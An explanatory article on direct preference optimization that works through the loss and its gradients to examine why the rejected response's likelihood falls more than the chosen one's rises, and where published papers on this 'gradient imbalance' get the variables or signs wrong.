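# Why DPO Suppresses Rejected Responses More Than It Promotes Chosen Ones

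## What does DPO train a model to do?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A judge has preferred one response in each pair, and training shifts the model towards it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then optimise the language model against that reward. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with an ordinary loss function. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

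In many DPO runs, the rejected response becomes far less likely, as intended, but the chosen response hardly gains probability and often loses it too. The loss can keep improving when this happens because DPO optimises a difference between log-probabilities.

### Log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model produces a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products are minute, so practitioners take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

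log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here π is the model being trained, called the policy. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.61, has a log-probability of −50. If the probability of every token falls to about 0.58, the log-probability of the response falls to −55. This small change per token makes the whole response e⁵, or about 148, times less likely.

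In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that usually precedes DPO, developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise log π(y | x) for each response. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) writes the SFT objective for its 7-billion-parameter chat model in this form. SFT has no way to mark a response as bad.

A preference pair supplies that missing information. It consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for winner and loser. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* software gives a simple example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut. To train Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written responses rated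 by GPT-4. They took the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Such data is called off-policy because the responses come from sources other than the model being trained, whereas on-policy data consists of responses sampled from that model.

### From preferences to a loss

To turn such choices into a training signal, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

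P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 5 has a 99.3% chance.

RLHF estimates r from the comparisons and then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the output of SFT. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has a known exact solution:

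π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy thus takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the results add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

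r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. This leaves the implicit reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which can be computed from two language models. It is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

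DPO puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and maximises the probability of the judge's actual choices. The loss for one pair is easiest to read in terms of the margin m, the rise in the chosen log-probability since the reference model minus the rise in the rejected one:

m = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

L = −log σ(βm)

At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The loss then declines towards zero as m grows, without ever reaching it. (Training software usually logs βm under the name of margin, so with β = 0.1 a logged value of 1.5 corresponds to m = 15.)

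The DPO loss for a pair uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model. It depends only on the chosen response's policy-to-reference log-ratio minus the rejected response's. Adding 10 to both of the policy's log-probabilities, or subtracting 10 from both, therefore doesn't change the loss. DPO needs less compute because Z(x) cancels, but Z(x) also connected each pair to all the other possible responses. Without it, a single pair constrains the gap between the policy's two log-probabilities but not their level.

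### The gradient and its factors

The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters follows in two steps. The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), and 1 − σ(u) equals σ(−u), so the derivative of −log σ(βm) with respect to m is −βσ(−βm). The reference model is frozen, which means that only the policy's two log-probabilities in m change with the parameters. The gradient of m is therefore ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x), and the chain rule gives

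∇L = −βσ(−βm) [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)].

The loss for a whole dataset averages this expression over its pairs.

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, which cancels the leading minus sign, so each update moves them in the direction of the bracketed term. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the two gradients in the bracket scores, or score vectors, s_w and s_l. The vector s_w is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen log-probability fastest, and a step along it is an SFT step on the chosen response. A step along −s_l is an SFT step on the rejected response with the sign reversed. DPO adds s_w and −s_l and multiplies the sum by a single number.

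That number, βσ(−βm), is the saturation weight. The factor σ(−βm) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, using the current implicit rewards, assigns to the wrong ordering of the pair. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly therefore count most, with a weight approaching β, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin count little. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate. For β = 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used for Zephyr, the weight shrinks as follows.

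| Margin m | Probability of the correct ordering | Loss | Saturation weight | Share of starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.0500 | 100% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.0269 | 54% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.00067 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 | 0.009% |

How quickly a pair's weight falls during training depends heavily on β. With β = 0.01, a pair at a margin of 50 would still have about 76% of its starting weight. Because the weight multiplies the whole bracket, a lower weight makes the update from that pair smaller without shifting it in favour of either response.

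### Three ways for a margin to grow

In an invented example, two responses both have a log-probability of −50 under the reference model. After training, the chosen response is at −55 and the rejected one is at −70. The chosen log-probability has changed by −5 and the rejected one by −20, so the margin is −5 − (−20) = +15. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.0, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.201, and the probability of the correct ordering has risen from 50% to 82%. The training has worked by DPO's own measure, even though the model is now about 148 times less likely to produce the chosen response and about 485 million times less likely to produce the rejected one.

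The same margin can come about quite differently. Chen and colleagues distinguish three pathways, which the invented pair can illustrate:

| Pathway | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise, the chosen one faster | −50 → −30 | −50 → −45 | +15 |
| Both fall, the chosen one more slowly | −50 → −55 | −50 → −70 | +15 |
| They part | −50 → −45 | −50 → −60 | +15 |

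Every row has the same loss, 0.201, and the same saturation weight, about 0.018, so the DPO objective doesn't rank any row above another. Chen and colleagues treat parting as the natural aim for a model that has already been through SFT, though they grant that it is not the best outcome everywhere. They count it as parting even when the chosen response only holds its level.

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely, since the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement: the chosen response becomes less likely during preference training while the margin grows. They define it formally by comparing the average log-probability of the chosen responses before and after a run that lowered the loss, and they apply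 the same test to single pairs. Displacement can be benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, perhaps rewordings of it. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse. In their experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

Readers of the original paper would hardly expect this. Rafailov and colleagues labeled the two halves of the gradient "increase likelihood of y_w" and "decrease likelihood of y_l", and described the update in the same terms. Each label is right for its own half, but both halves change the same parameters, so lowering the likelihood of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one. The labels don't show whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely overall. In the paper's introduction, Rafailov and colleagues are more careful, claiming only that the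 update raises the chosen log-probability relative to the rejected one. *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, dismisses as a surface-level interpretation the stronger reading that DPO makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

Public training records from 2023 already contradicted it. One is a log put online by Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, which Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) cite in *3D-Properties* as evidence that both likelihoods tend to fall. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* shows the same pattern, with final log-probabilities on the evaluation pairs about 45 below the reference model's for chosen responses and about 83 below for rejected ones. The current DPO Trainer documentation says that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing the rejected response rather than promoting the chosen one. Yan and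 colleagues attribute this pattern to a gradient that acts more strongly on the rejected response, even though the formula above multiplies both score vectors by the same factor.

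## How strongly does the loss pull on each response?

Yan and colleagues' finding that the DPO loss has unequal gradients for the two responses and the formula with its single common factor are both correct, because they differentiate the same loss with respect to different variables. The formula's derivatives are taken with respect to the log-probabilities and are equal in size. Yan and colleagues differentiated with respect to the probabilities themselves, and those derivatives usually differ in size, often enormously.

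### One loss, three ratios

The gradient ratio is the size of the loss's derivative for the chosen response divided by the size of its derivative for the rejected response. A ratio below 1 means the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response, with respect to the variable used for differentiation.

The simplest variable is the log-probability, for which the derivatives follow directly from the gradient formula:

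∂L/∂log π(y_w | x) = −βσ(−βm)

∂L/∂log π(y_l | x) = +βσ(−βm)

The chosen weight d_w and the rejected weight d_l are the sizes of these derivatives. In standard DPO, both equal the saturation weight, so the gradient ratio is 1 for every pair and every β throughout training.

To switch to probabilities, one multiplies by the derivative of log π with respect to π, which is 1/π:

∂L/∂π(y_w | x) = −βσ(−βm) / π(y_w | x)

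∂L/∂π(y_l | x) = +βσ(−βm) / π(y_l | x)

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the derivative with respect to π(y_l | x) in this form. Dividing the derivative with respect to π(y_w | x) by this one cancels the common factor. The ratio of their magnitudes is π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x), so the derivative is larger for the less likely response.

A third option is to divide each probability by its value under the reference model. Let x₁ = π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) for the chosen response and x₂ = π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) for the rejected one. The same steps give a gradient ratio of x₂/x₁. Since the margin m is log x₁ − log x₂, this ratio equals e^(−m) and depends only on the margin. All three pathways to a margin of 15 in the earlier table therefore have the same ratio, about 1 to 3.3 million, whether the chosen log-probability rose by 20 or fell by 5.

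Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, illustrate the imbalance with a pair for which π(y_w | x) = 0.10 and π(y_l | x) = 0.02, and for which the reference model gives both responses the same probability. With β = 0.1 and a reference probability of 0.05 for each, the derivatives are:

| Variable | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.046 | +0.046 | 1 |
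| Probability | −0.46 | +2.30 | 1/5 |
| Probability divided by reference value | −0.023 | +0.115 | 1/5 |

The rows differ only in their units. A derivative with respect to a probability measures the effect of a fixed absolute change. Lowering the rejected probability by 0.001, from 0.020 to 0.019, widens the margin by 0.051, while raising the chosen probability by 0.001, from 0.100 to 0.101, widens it by only 0.010. But 0.001 is 5% of the rejected probability and 1% of the chosen one. If each probability changes by 1% of its own value, the margin widens by about 0.010 in both cases, which is why the ratio in the first row is 1. None of the three ratios alone determines how far each probability moves in an actual update.

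The last two rows agree only because the reference probabilities are equal. If the reference model had given the chosen response a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.02, x₁ would be 1/3 and x₂ would be 1. The third ratio would then be 3, while the second would still be 1/5. For the same pair, the loss would be more sensitive to the rejected response in probabilities, more sensitive to the chosen response in x₁ and x₂, and equally sensitive to both in log-probabilities.

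Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's gradients for log-probabilities are balanced by construction, and they place the asymmetry in the other two variables. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, does not keep the variables apart. One of its propositions wrongly states that the derivative is larger for the rejected log-probability than for the chosen one whenever the chosen response is more likely, but the two derivatives are always equal in size.

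### The origin of the claim

The claim that DPO has a lopsided gradient goes back to April 2024, when Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, set out to explain why models trained with DPO learn to avoid bad responses more readily than to produce good ones. They wrote the loss for one pair in terms of x₁ and x₂,

L = −log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) ),

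and differentiated it:

∂L/∂x₁ = −β x₂^β / ( x₁ (x₁^β + x₂^β) )

∂L/∂x₂ = β x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

These are the derivatives from the third option above, with the saturation weight written out, and their ratio is x₂/x₁. During training, x₁ tends to rise above 1 and x₂ to fall below it, so the ratio drops below 1 and moves towards 0. Feng and colleagues concluded that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, and that it teaches a model too much about poor responses and too little about good ones. They left experiments to future work.

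Feng and colleagues also drew the gradient as a field of arrows on a plane, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical. They set both reference probabilities to 1, so the axes show plain probabilities from 0 to 1. At the top left, where the rejected response is likely and the chosen one is not, x₁ rises rapidly and x₂ changes little. At the top right, where both are likely, both variables move in the desired direction but only slightly, and they warn that training may have trouble escaping a saddle point, a flat spot that isn't a minimum. Along the bottom, where the rejected response is very unlikely, x₂ falls rapidly and x₁ hardly changes. They argue that because the arrows differ so much from place to place, the outcome of DPO depends on where SFT has left the model.

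Putting numbers into their formulas, with β = 0.1, gives the following sizes near the four corners.

| Corner | π(y_w) | π(y_l) | Derivative for chosen | Derivative for rejected | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.064 | 18 |
| Top right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.86 | 1/18 |

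The description of the bottom edge fits the bottom right corner but not the bottom left, where the two derivatives are equal and both large. The rejected response has the larger derivative below the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and the chosen response has the larger one above it. The top right corner can't occur when the axes are plain probabilities, because two different responses to one prompt can't each have a probability of 0.90.

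### Is the ratio always below 1?

The ratio x₂/x₁ is below 1 exactly when the pair's margin is positive. At the first step of every DPO run, the policy equals the reference model, so x₁, x₂ and their ratio are all 1. Later, a pair can have a negative margin, for instance because updates from other pairs have moved its two responses the wrong way, and its ratio is then above 1. Feng and colleagues state that the ratio is below 1 for any preference pair, but both cases are counterexamples, as is their own top left region. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat the derivation in *SGDPO* but are more careful, describing the ratio as falling below 1 as training progresses.

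A positive margin doesn't require x₁ to rise above 1, although Feng and colleagues assumed it would. In the Zephyr run, the margin ended at about 38 even though both log-probabilities fell. That margin corresponds to a ratio of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, an extreme imbalance by this measure.

The ratio of plain probabilities need not start at 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one. Without the reference model, the two probabilities have no common starting point, so a fall in the rejected one and a rise in the chosen one don't guarantee that the rejected one ends up smaller. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) uses the argument of Feng and colleagues to show that DPO is biased towards the rejected response, but is wrong to add that the conclusion holds just as trivially without the reference model.

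On real preference data, models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, both before and after preference training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Reference models had low accuracy on most preference datasets, even though many had probably trained on the preferred responses. Models already trained with DPO or RLHF, including a DPO-trained Zephyr, also scored low on most datasets. Whenever a model ranks a pair wrongly by total probability, the loss derivative is larger for the chosen response.

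### What happens when the rejected response becomes very unlikely

Yan and colleagues took the analysis to its limit by letting the rejected probability go to zero while the chosen one stays fixed. Let α stand for (π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))^β, a constant. The loss for one pair is then log(1 + α (π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x))^β), and for a very small π(y_l | x) the saturation weight is approximately

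βσ(−βm) ≈ αβ (π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x))^β.

The factor shared by both derivatives shrinks as π(y_l | x) shrinks, but only as its β-th power, which is very slow for β = 0.1. The derivative for the chosen probability is this factor divided by π(y_w | x), which is fixed, so it goes to 0. The derivative for the rejected probability is the same factor divided by π(y_l | x), so it scales as π(y_l | x)^(β − 1). As π(y_l | x) shrinks, this grows without limit if β is below 1, levels off at a finite value if β = 1, and goes to 0 if β is larger. β is usually set well below 1, and Feng and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

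Continuing the earlier example, with π(y_w | x) fixed at 0.10, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1:

| π(y_l) | Saturation weight | Derivative for chosen probability | Derivative for rejected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.033 | 0.33 | 330 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.017 | 0.17 | 1.7 million |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

Yan and colleagues interpret the two limits as a loss of control, in which DPO gradually stops steering the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. A less dramatic reading, based on the second column, is that the derivative for the chosen probability vanishes because the pair is nearly fitted and the saturation weight is approaching zero. The derivative for the rejected log-probability shrinks by exactly the same factor. The entries in the last column grow without bound only because they are that shrinking weight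 divided by a probability that shrinks much faster. Yan and colleagues also tracked both derivatives while training a model with DPO on mathematics problems, using on-policy responses. The derivative for rejected responses grew and the one for chosen responses stayed almost unchanged, as expected when the rejected probabilities are falling.

In an appendix to the same paper, Yan and colleagues report a result that points the other way. They carry the derivatives further back, from the probability of a whole response to the logits of its tokens. If a token has probability p, the derivative for its logit has size C(1 − p), where C depends on the pair of responses. This holds for both the chosen and the rejected response, with opposite signs. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a derivative of size 0.1C, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a derivative of size 0.99C, so the sizes differ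 by a factor of about ten rather than trillions. Yan and colleagues accept that the two responses' gradients are on the same scale here and that DPO may cause no numerical instability for a single token, but they maintain that the imbalance still matters for the generation of a whole sequence.

Other researchers have applied the factor 1/π to the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) write each score vector as ∇π/π and infer that a response receives stronger updates if it is already unlikely. *InfoPO* (2025) similarly argues that the gradient norm becomes extremely large as the rejected probability approaches zero. Both papers overlook the numerator. By the chain rule, ∇π is itself π times the score vector, so the small probability cancels. This leaves the score vector multiplied by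 the saturation weight, which is falling.

### Balanced and imbalanced losses

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the ratio into a formal classification. They call a preference loss balanced if

E[ ∂L/∂π(y_w | x) + ∂L/∂π(y_l | x) ] = 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. A loss that fails this test is positively imbalanced if the derivative for the chosen probability is the larger in size, and otherwise negatively imbalanced. They then state, as a corollary and without any condition, that the standard DPO loss is negatively imbalanced, and they name this imbalance as the root cause of DPO's limitations.

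The corollary needs the condition that the chosen response is likelier than the rejected one, because Ma and colleagues' formula for the ratio makes a pair negatively imbalanced only in that case. They deal with the opposite case later in the same paper, where they design a correction to the loss. One version of the correction has a lower bound that keeps it from weakening the gradient for the chosen response when that response is less likely.

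To show that the imbalance is peculiar to DPO, Ma and colleagues compare it with RLHF based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm developers have most often used for RLHF. The loss that trains the reward model in RLHF has derivatives of equal size with respect to the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Yan and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that reward models don't have this imbalance.

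However, this comparison uses different variables for the two methods. A reward model's output corresponds to DPO's implicit reward, which is a log-probability shifted by a constant and multiplied by β. The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen and rejected implicit rewards are −σ(−βm) and +σ(−βm), which are equal in size, just as for a reward model. The unequal derivatives appear only for probabilities, which a reward model doesn't have. This calculation therefore gives no reason to expect DPO and reward modelling to train differently, though they may well do so for other reasons.

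### The effect of length

For whole responses, the ratio of probabilities depends heavily on length. Suppose every token in both responses has a log-probability of −0.5, or a probability of about 0.61. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their log-probabilities are −100 and −50. The gradient ratio is then e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, in favour of the chosen response. If the lengths are swapped, the ratio is about 2 × 10⁻²². A ten-token difference in length changes it by a factor of about 148. The ratio x₂/x₁ doesn't have this problem at the start of training, when it is 1 for responses of any length.

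Length also makes the average in Ma and colleagues' definition sensitive to a single response. Each derivative is divided by a probability, so the least likely response in the dataset, usually one of the longest, outweighs all the others combined. Whether the average is positive or negative may then depend on whether that response was chosen or rejected.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to explain verbosity. Models often write longer answers after DPO. Many researchers attribute this to preference data in which the chosen responses are mostly longer than the rejected ones, and Liu and colleagues argue that the loss itself also contributes. If the chosen response is longer, it probably has the lower probability, so its derivative is larger and DPO mainly makes the long response more likely. If the rejected response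 is longer, DPO mainly makes that response less likely, but this doesn't mean that the model will favour the short chosen one. Pairs with a longer chosen response therefore lengthen the model's answers more than pairs with a longer rejected response shorten them.

Liu and colleagues' measurements confirm that length dominates the ratio. During training on UltraFeedback, the longer response in a pair generally had the lower log-probability, whether it was chosen or rejected. They then counted only as many tokens of each response as the shorter one contained. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose by 18.37 in pairs with a longer chosen response and fell by 13.68 in the others. These shifts change the gradient ratio by factors of about 95 million and 870,000.

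It is less clear that the ratio explains the verbosity. Feng and colleagues used a gradient ratio to explain why chosen responses gain so little. Liu and colleagues cite them for the derivation but use a gradient ratio to explain why long chosen responses gain so much. If most chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, the ratio of probabilities is above 1 for most pairs. By the reasoning of Feng and colleagues, DPO should then promote chosen responses more than it suppresses rejected ones.

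Length bias can also be explained without derivatives with respect to probabilities. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes it to the fact that both the implicit reward and the score vector are sums over tokens. A much longer chosen response adds more terms to each sum, which can inflate its reward and increase its share of the update even though d_w and d_l are equal. For the same reason, a short chosen response of better quality can have its reward underestimated and its share of the update reduced. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives a similar reason for training its model on the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum. That change divides each response's weight by its length, so the gradient ratio for whole-response log-probabilities changes from 1 to the rejected response's length divided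 by the chosen response's length.

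## Does a larger gradient mean the rejected response falls faster?

Yan and colleagues argue that the rejected response's probability falls faster than the chosen response's rises, because the loss has a larger derivative with respect to the rejected probability.

Training changes the model's parameters, and the probabilities change as a result. How fast a response's probability moves therefore depends on how sensitive it is to the parameters, as well as on the derivative of the loss with respect to it. If gradient descent changed the two probabilities directly, each would move in proportion to its own derivative, and for the pair with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the rejected probability would fall five times as fast as the chosen one rose. Such updates would soon make a probability negative. In the earlier example, where the rejected probability was 10⁻⁸ and the derivative was 1.7 million,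 any step size above about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ would do so.

### From probabilities to parameters

Because ∇π is π times the score vector, a given change in the parameters moves an unlikely response's probability very little in absolute terms. This is the factor that cancels the 1/π in the loss derivative:

[βσ(−βm) / π(y_l | x)] · [π(y_l | x) s_l] = βσ(−βm) s_l

In the earlier example, the coefficient of s_l shrank by a factor of almost 40 because the rejected probability fell from 0.02 to 10⁻²⁰.

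The score vector's length is bounded. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves this for any softmax policy, assuming that each logit's gradient with respect to the parameters has a length of at most some constant B. The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Both terms have a length of at most B, so their difference has a length of at most 2B, and the score vector for a response of H tokens has a length of at most 2HB. This bound doesn't depend on the response's probability, so for 100 tokens it is 200B whether the probability is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the assumption holds, the extremely large gradient norm that *InfoPO* predicts as the rejected response's probability approaches zero can't occur.

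Below that limit, unlikely tokens do produce larger gradients than likely ones, in line with the factor 1 − p that Yan and colleagues found for the logit of a token with probability p. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the exact size of the gradient for that logit, which is the saturation weight times 1 − p. For every other token's logit, the size is the saturation weight times that other token's probability. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on 1 − p in reinforcement learning. They proved that the gradient from a single token, measured at any layer of the network, lies between two values proportional to 1 − p, provided that each layer stretches or shrinks signals only within fixed limits. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, the gradient for all its parameters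 was also roughly proportional to 1 − p.

This leaves a modest asymmetry. Suppose the log-probability of a 100-token rejected response falls from −50 to −120, so that the average probability per token (the geometric mean) falls from about 0.61 to 0.30. The factor 1 − p then rises from 0.39 to 0.70, which is less than double, while 1/π grows by a factor of e⁷⁰, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If the tokens of the chosen response become more likely in the meantime, their gradients shrink. The rejected score vector may then be longer than the chosen one, but by far less than the factors in the gradient ratio.

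Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what this means for the probabilities themselves. After one small step with learning rate η on a single pair, they change by approximately

Δπ(y_w | x) = +ηβσ(−βm) · π(y_w | x) · (‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l)

Δπ(y_l | x) = −ηβσ(−βm) · π(y_l | x) · (‖s_l‖² − s_w·s_l)

Each change contains a factor of π, whereas the loss derivative contained 1/π. The last bracket is the squared length of the response's own score vector minus its dot product with the other response's score vector. If the chosen response's score vector is longer, the chosen response is certain to gain probability. If the rejected response's score vector is longer, the rejected response is certain to lose probability, but the chosen one may gain or lose.

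Jian and colleagues tracked these terms while training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The chosen log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and its bracket changed from positive to negative as it did. The rejected log-probability fell throughout. They also plotted the logarithm of the ratio of the change in chosen probability to the change in rejected probability, using plain probabilities. It stayed positive and grew, so the chosen probability moved further than the rejected one. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the gradient ratio, though the result comes from only one small model.

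### One pair with independent logits

In a real network, the lengths and the overlap of the score vectors depend on the architecture and the text. The independent-logit model removes both influences, which makes it possible to see what the loss does by itself. Every possible response i to a prompt has its own adjustable logit z_i, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y_i | x) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

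The sum in the denominator is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, and the margin m is z_w − z_l minus the same difference under the reference model. One gradient step raises z_w by δ = ηβσ(−βm), lowers z_l by the same δ, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

The log-probability of a response is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum. For a small step, that logarithm changes by π(y_w | x)δ − π(y_l | x)δ. Writing d for π(y_w | x) − π(y_l | x), the change is dδ, and therefore

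Δ log π(y_w | x) = δ − dδ = +δ(1 − d)

Δ log π(y_l | x) = −δ − dδ = −δ(1 + d)

If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, d is 0.08. The chosen log-probability rises by 0.92δ and the rejected one falls by 1.08δ. In terms of probability, the chosen response gains 0.10 × 0.92δ = 0.092δ and the rejected one loses 0.02 × 1.08δ = 0.0216δ. The chosen probability moves about 4.3 times as far as the rejected one, even though the loss derivative with respect to the chosen probability is only a fifth as large. The other responses together lose the remaining 0.0704δ.

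| π(y_w) | π(y_l) | Ratio of loss derivatives for probabilities | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen probability | Rejected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1/5 | +0.92δ | −1.08δ | +0.092δ | −0.022δ |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | +1.08δ | −0.92δ | +0.022δ | −0.092δ |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 1/18 | +0.15δ | −1.85δ | +0.135δ | −0.093δ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁵ | 1/100,000 | +δ | −δ | +10⁻²⁰δ | −10⁻²⁵δ |

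This reversal always occurs when changes are measured in plain probability. The size of the chosen response's change minus the size of the rejected response's change is d(1 − π(y_w | x) − π(y_l | x)), where d = π(y_w | x) − π(y_l | x). This has the same sign as d, so the likelier response, which has the smaller loss derivative, always moves further.

The claim is right about the direction for log-probabilities when the chosen response is the likelier one, since the rejected response then falls by more than the chosen one rises. The two changes differ by a factor of (1 + d)/(1 − d), which is 1.17 in the first row and about 12 in the third. They differ because of the softmax, where raising the logit of an already likely response also noticeably raises the sum in the denominator, which lowers every log-probability. Whole responses of ordinary length are so unlikely that d is practically zero,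 so their log-probabilities would move by practically equal amounts in opposite directions. A margin of 38, like the one in the Zephyr run, would then consist of a rise of 19 and a fall of 19, but the actual changes were −45 for the chosen response and −83 for the rejected one.

Training on a single pair can't lower the chosen response's probability in this model, because d is always below 1. This holds for large steps too, because a step multiplies the numerator of that probability by e^δ and the denominator by at most the same factor.

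The model exactly describes one special case of a real network. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) studies one-token answers such as "Yes" and "No" and trains only the unembedding matrix, the network's last layer, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. DPO then changes the rows of the preferred and rejected tokens by exactly opposite amounts, so for a single pair the two logits move by +δ and −δ. Razin, Malladi and colleagues study a less restricted setting, where the two responses share trainable parameters, and prove that training on even a single pair of one-token responses can lower the probability of the chosen one if the two tokens have similar unembeddings.

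### Several pairs on one prompt

Ma and colleagues use this kind of model to analyze gradient imbalance. They assume that the gradients of all logits with respect to the parameters have about the same length g and are almost orthogonal, and they set β to 1. By their first theorem, one pair raises the chosen logit by ηg²(1 − κ) and lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, where κ is the probability that the model assigns to the observed preference. The update to the logits is therefore symmetrical, although the paper sets out to explain an asymmetry.

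The authors support the orthogonality assumption by noting that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. But responses to the same prompt are hardly random, since they often share words and structure. The authors also measured a negative average cosine between the logit gradients and concluded that it would weaken DPO's updates, but their formula has a sign error. A cosine of c multiplies both logit changes by 1 − c, so a negative cosine strengthens both by the same factor.

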